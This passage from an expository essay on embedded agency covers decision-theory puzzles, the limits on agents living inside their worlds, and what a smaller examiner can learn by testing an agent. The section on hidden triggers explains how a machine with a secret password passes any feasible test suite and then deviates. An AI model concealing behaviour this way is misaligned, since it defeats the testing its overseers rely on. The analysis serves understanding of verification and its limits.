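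This isn't enough if the agent works out what the predictor has done before comparing policies. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) therefore has the agent choose its policy early in its computation. The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It first runs the inductor for a short time and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy. Then it runs the inductor for much longer and uses what it learns to carry out that policy.

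In Drescher's problem, the agent first chooses a policy, before it can compute the predictor's output. At that stage, a policy of taking one box is still correlated with a full box. If this first stage is short enough, the weaker predictor can run it too and see which policy the agent has chosen. If the predictor fills the box whenever the chance of taking one box is at least 95%, the agent does best by taking one box 95% of the time, for an average of $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to that chance, the agent does best by always taking one box.

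The difficulty is deciding how long the first stage should last. The agent's beliefs are still unreliable if it is too short, and the agent already knows what is in the box if it is too long. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" and offers no rule for finding the right length.

The method also seems to fail in the Troll Bridge problem. The agent's program occasionally makes it cross a bridge only as an experiment, and when it does, a troll blows up the bridge. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing turns out badly. It would then cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing turns out badly, crossing does turn out badly. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing turns out badly, and from then on it stays off a bridge it could have crossed safely. Demski sketches this argument for policy selection and concludes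 that shortening the first stage only delays the failure.

Asymptotic decision theory avoids experiments. The agent considers many hypotheses about how its payoff depends on its program, and favours the most optimistic one that still fits the evidence. According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, this gives the right answer in Drescher's problem. However, optimism can make the agent keep repeating a harmful action. Suppose that pressing a button always gives an electric shock. For every n, there is a hypothesis that the shocks stop after n presses and the button then pays out forever. After each shock, the evidence still fits a hypothesis that the next press will pay out, so the agent keeps pressing. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent has only a finite list of environments, so it would run out of such hypotheses. Asymptotic decision theory also treats each choice separately,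 so it doesn't naturally handle plans with several steps.

### Is the problem unfair?

Chris Leong raised the question of whether Drescher's problem is fair in the title of a 2018 post listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page. Under one common standard, a fair problem rewards agents for what they do, regardless of how they decide to do it. Drescher's problem fails this test because two programs can both take one box and get different rewards. If the predictor can work out only the first program's choice, the first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing. A game could also reward agents for considering their options in alphabetical order, and losing it would hardly count against an agent's reasoning.

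The comparison with alphabetical order is inexact because the predictor rewards any program whose choice it can establish, whatever method the program uses. Such predictors are also common outside puzzles. For example, a lender has to judge whether a borrower will repay without being able to reproduce the borrower's thinking.

Someone who defends taking both boxes can still say that the agent makes no mistake when it chooses, because the closed box is already empty. Critch considers a similar argument about two FairBots that print their answers at the same time in separate rooms. Neither answer can affect the other, so one FairBot could seemingly gain by defecting. Critch replies that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, so the better payoff was never available. For the same reason, no program can get $1,001,000 in Slepnev's model, but a one-line program can get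 $1,000,000.

A different objection is that the agent has no reason to trust the predictor. An agent with far more computing power could run the predictor and do the opposite, so nothing guarantees the prediction will be right. If the game repeats, the agent can learn that the box tends to be full when it decides quickly and takes one box, and empty when it runs long computations first. But unless it cares enough about later rounds, this gives it no reason to take one box. In the last round, or if it cares mostly about the present, it will take both.

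One reply is that an agent may be able to contradict the predictor without having any motive to do so. A decision also takes time to compute, so if the agent settles on one box early enough, even a slow predictor can detect its choice. The agent could learn to decide early by practising on smaller versions of the problem. It might still realize too late that it should have decided early, and by then its best option is to take both boxes.

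## Can an agent inside an environment be more complex than the environment?

An agent that is part of a world can't have more working memory than that world, but its shortest description can be far longer than the world's. For example, a program of a few lines can print every million-bit string, and most of those strings have no description much shorter than a million bits.

For an embedded agent, the environment is a whole world that includes the agent. Its surroundings are everything else in that world.

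### Agents made of the same parts as their world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) introduce the subject with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, watching the screen and pressing buttons. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed set of inputs and outputs, she is smaller than her world, she can reason about and modify herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

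Hutter's AIXI resembles Alexei. AIXI considers every computable environment, but no program can compute AIXI, so it doesn't fit inside any of them.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) moves the agent into its environment in two steps. In the first, the agent's code and memory are stored in the environment, which can read and overwrite them, while a separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the code. This step alone gives the agent a new way to fail, because for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Such an environment has to detect the agent's code, so its description is about as long as the agent's, as in the diagonal construction. But the reward depends on the code itself, so a different program that behaved identically would still receive 1.

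In the second step, the environment also does the agent's computing. Orseau and Ring describe a Turing machine that uses the agent's tape like any of its other tapes. The agent then has only as much memory and computing power as the environment provides. A programmer chooses the agent's starting state, which can be no longer than a fixed number of bits, and the environment's rules determine everything that follows.

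Their example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that all follow one simple rule. The agent starts as a square of cells that includes a pattern called its heart, and it scores 1 for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best agent is the starting square whose heart survives longest on average. The agent may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between it and the rest of the grid may disappear. Demski and Garrabrant object that this defines intelligence from the viewpoint of a designer outside the world, a viewpoint an embedded agent can never take.

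### How much of the world fits in memory

If a world has W bits of memory in total, no agent in it can have more than W bits, because the agent's state is part of the world's state. An agent can still have more memory than its surroundings. With 20 bits of memory and 5 bits of surroundings, it can record the surroundings in full and have 15 bits left over. If the sizes are reversed, the agent has only 32 possible memory states to represent about a million possible states of its surroundings.

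An agent can sometimes have a complete model of its world, despite the common argument that the model would have to include the agent, which includes the model, and so on without end. Suppose an agent has 5 bits of memory that always copy the 5 bits around it. Anyone who knows this rule, including the agent, can work out all 10 bits of the world from those 5. Programs can also obtain their own text, as Wolpert's self-simulating worlds require.

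The limit is on how many worlds an agent can tell apart. The 10-bit world has 1,024 possible states, and the agent's memory matches its surroundings in only 32 of them. But the actual world may be one of those 32. If the surroundings are a billion zeros, even a tiny memory can hold a full description of them.

### The missing bits are in the address

For any part of a world,

K(part) ≤ K(world) + K(address) + c,

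where the address is whatever information picks out the part, and c is a constant. The reason is simple: a program can generate the world, go to the address and copy out what it finds there.

Suppose the world is a list of all million-bit strings in numerical order. The string that represents the number x begins after 1,000,000 × x bits, so its address is x, which is the string itself. Few of these strings have a much shorter description, so giving a string's address usually takes about as many bits as writing out the string.

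In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) considers, as a theory of physics, the sequence made by writing the binary numbers one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). This sequence contains every finite string, so if the history of our universe fits into a finite recording, the sequence includes that recording. The program that prints the sequence is much shorter than any serious physical theory, but specifying where the recording starts takes about as many bits as the recording itself.

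A short program can also run agents of every length. It runs one step of the first program, then a step of each of the first two, then a step of each of the first three, and so on forever. Every possible agent program eventually runs in this world, but the instructions for finding one can be almost as long as the agent, because its address is essentially its own text. The earlier bound for an environment that runs an agent, K(agent) ≤ K(environment) + c, depended on those instructions being short. This world also needs unlimited memory, so it doesn't contradict the limit on working memory.

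An inhabitant that doesn't know its address gains little from knowing the short program. Suppose an observer in the list of million-bit strings has seen the first 100 bits of its own string. Exactly half of the strings that begin with those 100 bits continue with a 0, so the observer can't predict the next bit better than chance. Hutter therefore proposes to judge a theory by its own length plus the length of the observer's address. By that standard, the list of all strings is one of the longest theories, although it is one of the shortest when the address isn't counted.

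### What simple laws imply

In our universe, an agent's address may be short. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 bits pick out one of seven billion people. Specifying the moment to within the Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds, takes roughly another 202 bits, for a total of 313 bits.

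Hutter's rough guess for the laws themselves is a program of 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and the shortest version might be a tenth of that. Suppose the universe followed these laws from a simple starting state, with no random events. The exact state of anyone's brain at any moment would then have a description length of at most about 20 kilobytes, plus a short rule for marking out the brain, so nobody could be much more complex than the universe itself. Like the trained AlphaZero, the brain would look complicated because it was the result of a very long computation.

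Random events change this, and Hutter's figures leave them out. When a measurement has several possible outcomes, quantum mechanics gives only their probabilities. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, considers an experimenter who measures the spins of n atoms, each equally likely to be up or down, and records the results. The record is n random bits, so its description length is about n bits.

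Whether those bits count toward the description of the world depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. If each measurement selects a single outcome at random, it adds one bit to that description. In the "many worlds" interpretation, all 2^n possible records of n measurements exist in separate branches, so the description of the whole stays short, and the n bits specify one branch. An experimenter who has stored the results of a billion measurements has a description length of at least about a billion bits under either interpretation, but can be far more complex than the world only under many worlds.

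Tegmark suggests that the universe as a whole may contain almost no information if it began in a simple state. Ćirković argues in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* that this also requires the universe's branches to be completely separate, since any links between them could hold an enormous amount of information. Tegmark's suggestion is also incompatible with Stephen Hawking's idea that evaporating black holes destroy information. Ćirković adds that physics deals with the information observers can find in their own branch, however simple the whole may be.

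Simple laws therefore don't limit the complexity of the agents that live under them, but they do guarantee that an agent with a short address has a short description. That description may be unusable, because computing the agent from it may take the whole history of the universe.

### Physical limits on memory and computing

Physics also limits working memory. The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, applies to any system with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R. The system can hold at most

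2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter within a radius of 10 centimetres, this is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. A related limit depends only on surface area. Aaronson, in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, gives it as roughly 10^69 qubits (quantum bits) per square metre, which would allow the same sphere about 10^68. Black holes reach this limit, and ordinary matter is nowhere near it.

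Lloyd's 2002 paper *Computational capacity of the universe* estimated the totals for the universe out to its horizon, the greatest distance from which information could have reached us since the big bang. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, which is about 5 × 10^50 for one kilogram of matter. Lloyd multiplied the limit for all the matter within the horizon by the age of the universe.

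| Quantity | Estimate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Operations since the big bang | 10^120 | Standard big-bang model; all the energy of matter goes into computing |
| Bits in matter and energy | 10^90 | All matter turns into radiation, the state with the most entropy |
| Bits including gravity | 10^120 | The surface-area limit applies to the universe as a whole |

Lloyd's calculations ignore small numerical factors, and the estimates that include gravity are provisional because there is no complete quantum theory of it. Aaronson gives an upper bound of about 10^122 qubits for the observable universe, which he says may be extremely loose. This bound assumes that the cosmological constant, which drives the expansion of the universe, really is constant. None of these figures applies to anything beyond the horizon.

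Lloyd points out that the same numbers are lower limits on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately. No agent inside the universe could run such a simulation as fast as events happen, because the agent has only part of the universe's energy. A one-kilogram agent with 10^42 bits can't have a separate record for each possible state of a universe with 10^90 bits, but it would have room for more than 10^36 copies of Hutter's 20,000-byte program.

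### The big world hypothesis

Machine learning researchers Javed and Sutton proposed the "big world hypothesis" in 2024. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as the hypothesis that the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent experiences the world as constantly changing.

For example, suppose the temperature follows exactly the same pattern every year. An agent that could store 365 temperatures would learn the pattern and could then stop learning. An agent that can store only one number does better if it keeps updating that number than if it settles on the yearly average, even though the pattern never changes.

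Researchers have usually modelled a limited agent by capping its memory, computing or energy. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the limit from the agent being part of its world. It places the agent in a "universal-local environment", which can run any algorithm and in which every cell follows the same rule, based on a finite number of nearby cells. In the Game of Life, for example, each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours, and the grid is infinite, so a computation can always use more space.

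The agent is an automaton built from a finite number of these cells. Some hold its inputs, some its outputs and the rest its internal state. If outside events can affect the internal state only through the input cells, the agent is like an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that sees only part of its environment.

Proposition 3 of the paper states that the agent's capacity is at most the size of its internal state space. Because the state space is finite, the agent cannot produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. This is the counting argument for finite automata again. Lewandowski and colleagues mention two more constraints. An agent can't be arbitrarily small, so it can't observe the finest details of its world, and the world may need several steps to carry out one of the agent's steps.

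A finite capacity doesn't by itself make the world hard for an agent. If the rest of the grid is empty, a small agent can know everything about it. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore give the agent a goal for which more capacity always helps. They call it interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

Behaviour means the agent's inputs and outputs over a chosen number of rounds, and the last term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour when given the past. An agent that always receives and outputs 0 has almost no interactivity, because its future is simple. An agent that outputs coin flips also has almost none, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. If the million-round echo agent from earlier receives coin flips as inputs, its next million outputs are a million random bits that already appear in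 its past, so its interactivity over those rounds is about a million bits.

For the best agent with capacity C, they give the bounds

αC − O(1) < interactivity ≤ C + O(1),

where α is an unspecified number below 1 and O(1) stands for a constant that doesn't depend on the agent. For the lower bound, the agent uses part of its memory to store its history and the rest to simulate a smaller agent. It searches through possible futures for one that is complex but predictable from the stored history. The upper bound relies on the agent generating its own behaviour, since a machine with capacity C can't generate anything much more complex than C.

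But behaviour includes inputs, which may come from outside. Suppose the surroundings repeatedly send the same random sequence of a billion bits. After the first billion rounds, an agent with a single state that always outputs 0 has an interactivity of about a billion bits. The constant in the upper bound must therefore account for the complexity of the agent's surroundings and can be far larger than C.

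### Linear and nonlinear networks

Description length is uncomputable, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors in their experiment. A predictor estimates the agent's future behaviour. They add up its squared errors over the next few steps twice, once with the predictor frozen and once with it learning as it goes. Interactivity is the frozen predictor's total minus the learning predictor's total. If the predictor stops learning, the totals are equal and interactivity is zero.

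The agent in the experiment sees only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and chooses the next one. There is no outside world. The agent plans 10 steps ahead and trains its policy to choose actions that the frozen predictor gets wrong and the learning predictor gets right. The predictor is always linear, so it only multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds up the results. The policy is a deep network of up to four layers. In one version every layer is linear, and in the other the network also uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

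The deep linear network sustained its interactivity. Its actions formed a slowly changing wave, which a fixed linear predictor could track briefly and a learning one could track indefinitely. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable pattern. Widening the linear network raised its interactivity slightly, while adding layers raised it a lot but made it less steady.

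This is weak evidence about nonlinear networks in general. Training has to pass corrections back through all 10 planned steps, so a four-layer network behaves like one with 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability may explain part of the difference. The experiment tests whether an agent can keep producing behaviour that is new but learnable. The agent has no surroundings, so the experiment can't show how either network would cope with a large world.

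### Can the true world be among an agent's hypotheses?

A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis on a list a probability and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in. The agent's problem is "realizable" if the true environment is on the list with a probability above zero. The halving algorithm and Solomonoff's bound both assume realizability.

Some guarantees hold without realizability. If a hypothesis starts with probability 1/1,024, the agent's predictions will never be more than 10 bits worse than that hypothesis's, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. But the agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses: heads comes up 25% of the time, or 75%. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each tail divides them by three. The agent becomes almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other,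 and keeps switching forever. Demski and Garrabrant add that the known results about how well AIXI acts, as opposed to how well it predicts, all assume realizability.

They argue that an embedded agent can't make this assumption, because it is too small to hold even one accurate model of its world. One objection is that a world can have a short definition. If ours is a simulation with a finite program, a large enough agent could store the program and its own address in the simulation. On Hutter's figures, this would take about 20 kilobytes. Random events don't prevent this, since a hypothesis only needs to give the right probabilities.

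Demski and Garrabrant accept part of this. They write that an agent might know the true laws and the starting state but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. This is a problem for Bayesian reasoning, which tests a hypothesis by comparing its predictions with what happens. An agent that can't compute the predictions can't tell whether its correct hypothesis is predicting well. They use the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs.

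Unlimited computing time wouldn't remove every difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and choose a different route, so any map will be wrong, however much the mapmaker knows. Agents that predict one another can face the same problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing another AIXI is outside the class of environments that AIXI considers, because no program can approximate the environment's probabilities in the way the class requires.

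*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the general form of this difficulty, known as the grain of truth problem. Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may have to lie outside it, as Hibbard's and Legg's learners do. If Alice and Bob both use such strategies, neither player's strategy is in the class the other assumed.

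One theoretical solution is the reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. When any definite answer would lead to a contradiction, it answers at random. Agents with access to the oracle can include each other among their hypotheses, but they still need unlimited computing power.

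Complete knowledge of the world would also include the agent's own behaviour, which can cause other problems. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take $5 or $10 and knows its own code. It searches for proofs of what each choice would pay, takes $5 if it can prove that $5 pays more, and otherwise takes $10. Consider the statement "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0". If the agent found a proof of this, it would take $5. The statement would then be true, because the agent would get $5 and logic counts any "if" statement as true when its condition is false. The agent can prove that finding a proof of the statement would make it true, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement itself and, given enough time to search, takes the $5.

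The claim that an agent's hypotheses can never include the true world is therefore too strong if it means that the agent can't store a correct definition of that world. The claim is much more plausible if a hypothesis must be something the agent can compute with, at least in worlds that contain other equally capable agents.

### Hypotheses that leave gaps

Another response is to let hypotheses describe only part of the world. Suppose every second bit of a sequence is 0, and the others come from a process too complex for the agent to model. The agent cannot hold a correct hypothesis about the whole sequence, but the partial hypothesis "every second bit is 0" is true and useful.

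Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning built on this idea. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) defines an imprecise belief as a convex set of probability distributions, meaning any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in it. The agent judges an action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. For example, suppose lever A gives an average reward of 0.4, and lever B's average varies between 0.5 and 0.9 for reasons the agent can't model. The agent pulls B because its worst-case average of 0.5 is higher than A's 0.4.

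Kosoy and Pathak study a repeated game of this kind. An adversary chooses a true but incomplete hypothesis and the learner doesn't know which. In each round the learner picks an action, and the adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the hypothesis allows. Regret is the difference between what the learner earns and what it could guarantee if it knew the hypothesis. In their main case, actions and outcomes are lists of numbers, the reward is linear, and the hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating each action to its average outcome.

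A simple version of their learner plays the same action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. It also keeps a region of action–outcome pairs it treats as possible, which starts very small. For each block, it picks the action whose worst possible outcome is best, or an action for which the region contains no outcome. If the average falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only a few. The learner never has to learn about possibilities the adversary doesn't use.

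Over T rounds, this version's regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The full algorithm runs in polynomial time and reduces this to about √T, or 1,000. No learner can improve on √T by more than constant or logarithmic factors. But several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time learner can achieve comparable regret on them unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time.

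The guarantee is also weaker than an ordinary Bayesian one because it covers only the worst-case reward, so an agent may miss a better reward when its environment isn't hostile. It still requires a milder form of realizability, in which at least one of the agent's incomplete hypotheses is true. This is much easier to satisfy than having a complete and correct model of the world.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the first working agent of this type. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard reinforcement-learning agents, and it chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. So far it handles only problems that have a finite number of outcomes and in which one round doesn't affect the next.

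## What can an examiner smaller than the agent find out by testing it?

A small examiner can check answers that it couldn't work out alone, if it can ask follow-up questions and flip coins that the agent can't predict. It learns much less about how the agent will respond to untried inputs. How much outside tests can reveal about those responses depends on the agent's number of states, while checking answers depends mainly on computing time.

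### Experiments on an unknown machine

In 1956, Edward F. Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a finite automaton by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without opening it. He proved that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in a further experiment. If the longest experiment has N inputs, the other machine can copy the first for N inputs and then do something else. Finite observation can therefore set a lower limit on a system's number of states but never an upper one, as Fields (2012) points out in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*.

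An experiment can also destroy the information it was meant to find. Suppose a machine has states A, B and C. Input 0 produces a 1 in state A and a 0 in the others, and input 1 produces a 1 in state C and a 0 in the others. Whenever the output is 0, the machine moves to B. An examiner who knows all this and sends a 0 first can't tell whether the machine started in B or C, because both give the same output and lead to the same state. Sending a 1 first makes A and B indistinguishable for the same reason. With two copies of the machine in the same starting state, the examiner could always identify that state by sending a 0 to one and a 1 to the other.

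### Matching a machine to its specification

If the examiner can restart the machine and knows that it has at most m states, a finite set of tests is enough to check it against a specification, an automaton with n states that describes the correct behaviour. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently found the standard procedure, the W-method. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) describes each test as inputs that take the specification to one of its states, followed by any sequence of up to m − n + 1 inputs, and then inputs whose outputs tell the specification's states apart.

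For example, pushing a locked turnstile gives the output "locked". A coin unlocks it, and the next push gives "free" and locks it again. If the unknown machine has at most two states, three tests are enough:

- push, push
- coin, coin, push
- coin, push, push

A two-state machine that passes the tests responds differently to a push before and after the first coin, so it must be in one state before the coin and the other after it. The last push in each test then shows which state the machine had reached, and together the tests determine every transition. Any two-state machine that passes will therefore match the turnstile on inputs of any length.

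The number of tests needed rises steeply if the machine may have more states than the specification. For k possible inputs, a specification with n states and a machine with up to m states, *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (Larrauri and Bloem, 2022) puts the number at order n²·k^(m−n+1) and says no method does better in the worst case. With two inputs and 20 extra states, k^(m−n+1) is 2^21, or about two million, before multiplying by n².

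Twenty extra states is a very small allowance. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) note in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. If the specification has one state and the machine may have ten bits of working memory, the exponent is 1,024 and the number of tests has 309 digits.

### Why a hidden trigger defeats every test method

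Suppose the specification always answers 0. A machine with 21 states can do the same until it receives a certain 21-bit password, and then answer 1. It only has to count how many bits of the password have arrived in a row. There are 2,097,152 possible passwords, and each input bit can complete at most one of them, because the password has to match the last 21 bits. Any set of tests that catches all these machines must therefore contain at least 2,097,152 input bits.

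The agent doesn't have to be large to hide something this way. Its 21 states fit in five bits of working memory, and the password adds about 21 bits to its description length. A 100-bit password needs only seven bits of working memory, but no examiner could try all 2^100 possible passwords.

Frederick Hennie pointed out in 1964 that such experiments would be impractical if the machine could have many more states than its specification. Vaandrager and Melse propose limiting depth instead of the number of states. They assume that the examiner has a fixed list of input sequences, and that every state of the machine is at most d inputs away from a state reached by one of them. For the turnstile, the sequences are doing nothing and inserting a coin. With d = 10, the machine may have up to 3,071 states, whereas allowing ten extra states would limit it to 12.

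Vaandrager and Melse prove that several existing test methods, including the W-method, catch every fault in this larger class, while three other well-known methods can miss some. The new assumption suits ordinary programming errors, which often show up soon after some normal sequence of use. It does not help with a 21-bit password, because the last states of that machine are 20 inputs from the start.

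Programs that learn an automaton by experimenting with it have the same weakness. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that these programs commonly use such tests to check whether their current model is correct. A wrong model can pass if the real system has more states than the tests allow for.

An examiner who can tolerate rare failures needs far fewer tests. If an agent passes N randomly chosen tests, its failure rate on tests of that kind is below 3/N with about 95% confidence, because an agent with a failure rate of 3/N would pass them all only about 5% of the time. For example, 3,000 passes give about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, whatever the agent's size. This bound doesn't apply to inputs chosen in some other way. If a password triggers a failure, random tests will almost never include it, but someone who knows it could use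 it on the first day.

### A table that passes the Turing test

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could pass any such test of up to an hour. Programmers first list every conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible. Like Aaronson's table of conversations, the machine then only has to look up its replies. It finds a listed conversation that starts the way the current one has and types the next sentence from it.

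Block wrote that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers had done all the thinking. If that is right, an examiner can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is intelligent, because an intelligent agent could give the same replies as the machine. The examiner would also have to know how the agent produces its replies.

Block considered the objection that the list would be too long. If there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour-long conversation contains 100 of them, the list would need about 10^1500 conversations. Block replied that the length doesn't matter, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and a counterexample refutes a definition even if nobody could build it.

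### How long could a table last?

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts that the table is logically possible and asks what a judge can conclude about machines that could physically exist. If an agent can respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible series of questions, the chance that it responds sensibly to at least 75% of k randomly chosen series is at most e^(−k/16). This bound is about one in 500 for k = 100 and one in 10^27 for k = 1,000.

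The judge can thus draw conclusions about conversations that never took place. Storing replies to the questions actually asked takes little space, but a table that covers half of all possible questions doubles in size with each bit added to the questions.

Shieber assumes that each cube one Planck length (about 10^−35 metres) on a side can store one bit, so the observable universe could hold about 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200. A table of that size can cover about 670 bits of conversation. At roughly one bit per character of English, this is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even a table of 10^1200 bits would cover only about 800 words.

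In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also considered that replies must arrive in time. A table spread across the universe would be useless if an answer took billions of years to reach the judge.

| Storage available to the table | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| One bit per Planck-length cube, whole observable universe | 37 seconds |
| Same density, with replies arriving during the test | 27 seconds |
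| Limit based on surface area, with replies arriving during the test | 18 seconds |
| One terabit per cubic centimetre, within a radius of one mile | under 6 seconds |

These times are somewhat too short for a normal conversation, because the table only needs a branch for each thing the judge might write, and the table's replies follow from those. If the judge writes half the text, the limits roughly double. But a judge who types random letters uses nearly five bits per letter and exhausts a 670-bit table after about 140 letters.

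The calculation applies only to pure tables. Block had already suggested combining a smaller table with simple tricks, such as those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by turning the user's statements into questions. Block also imagined a computer that calculates the movement of every particle in a person's body, and so types whatever that person would have typed. Such a machine needs no exponentially large table, yet Block argues that it wouldn't be intelligent either. Shieber claims to have answered only the argument from the table, and leaves open whether another argument against the Turing test might succeed.

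McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions the toaster comparison. An automatic procedure, rather than a person, could produce the table from an intelligent program by computing every reply in advance, and it isn't obvious that the result would lack the program's intelligence. McDermott also notes that the table would have to store delays, since a person takes longer over a hard sum than an easy one. And the judges must not compare notes, because the table would give each of them the same answers to the same series of questions.

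Whichever side is right about intelligence, Shieber's judge, like an examiner using the W-method, can draw conclusions about an agent's untested behaviour or internal structure only with some outside limit on the agent, such as a maximum number of states or the storage capacity of the universe.

### Questions based on secret coin flips

Shieber's reply borrows from the theory of interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, an agent with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker examiner that a claim is true. The examiner can flip coins, ask questions and accept a small chance of error.

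The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines at each point, but they are not isomorphic. It is easy to prove that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the renaming. Proving that no renaming works is harder, because graphs with 1,000 points have about 10^2,568 possible renamings to rule out.

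Suppose the agent claims that two large graphs are not isomorphic. In each round:

1. The examiner flips a coin in secret to choose one of the graphs.
2. The examiner renames its points at random and sends the result to the agent.
3. The agent says which graph the examiner chose.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, an agent with enough computing power can compare the renamed graph with both originals and always tell which one was renamed. If they are isomorphic, the renamed graph is equally likely to have come from either original. Even an agent with unlimited computing power can then only guess, so it answers all 20 rounds correctly with probability 1 in 1,048,576.

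The examiner never compares the graphs. It only has to shuffle the points' names and remember one coin flip per round. Shuffling 1,000 points takes about 8,500 random bits in addition to the coin flip. The protocol works however hard the comparison is. Shieber describes the comparison as taking exponential time, but in 2015 László Babai announced a much faster, quasi-polynomial algorithm.

If the agent could see the coin, it could give the right answer without looking at the graphs. For the same reason, a record of the conversation doesn't convince anyone else. Two people who had agreed on the coin flips in advance could easily produce one. Shieber compares this with a staged demonstration of a chatbot, in which the questioner asks only what the program can handle. However, Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 how to convert any protocol of this kind into one in which the examiner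 reveals each coin flip at once, as long as the agent can't predict it.

Passing a test also doesn't show that the agent produced its answers itself. Block describes a player who faces two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at the same time by relaying each judge's messages to the other.

Coin flips also let a small examiner measure a much larger working memory. The examiner sends the agent a million coin flips without storing them, later asks for them back, and checks the answer with a fingerprint. Before starting, it secretly picks a random number r below the prime p = 2^61 − 1. As it sends each bit, it multiplies a running total by r, adds the bit and keeps the remainder after division by p. It then does the same with the bits the agent returns. If any of them are wrong, the two totals agree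 with probability less than one in a trillion.

The examiner needs only a few hundred bits of memory for this test. An agent whose memory is 1,000 bits too small would return the right string with probability at most 2^−1,000. Passing the test therefore shows that the agent, or whatever it is connected to, can store close to a million bits.

### Checking a count that nobody could repeat

The same approach can verify the result of an exponentially long calculation. Take the formula "(x or y) and (not x or not y)", and suppose the agent claims to know how many of its four possible assignments make it true. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

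(x + y − xy)(1 − xy)

equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up its values over all four assignments gives the right count, which is 2. Suppose the agent falsely claims 3.

1. The examiner asks for the sum over y = 0 and y = 1 as a polynomial in x. The true polynomial is the constant 1, since x + (1 − x) = 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 2, so the agent has to send a different one, such as 1 + x, whose values add up to 3.
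2. The examiner picks a random number for x, say 5. The agent's polynomial gives 6, while the true one gives 1. The agent must now defend the false claim that the expression adds up to 6 over y = 0 and y = 1 when x is 5.
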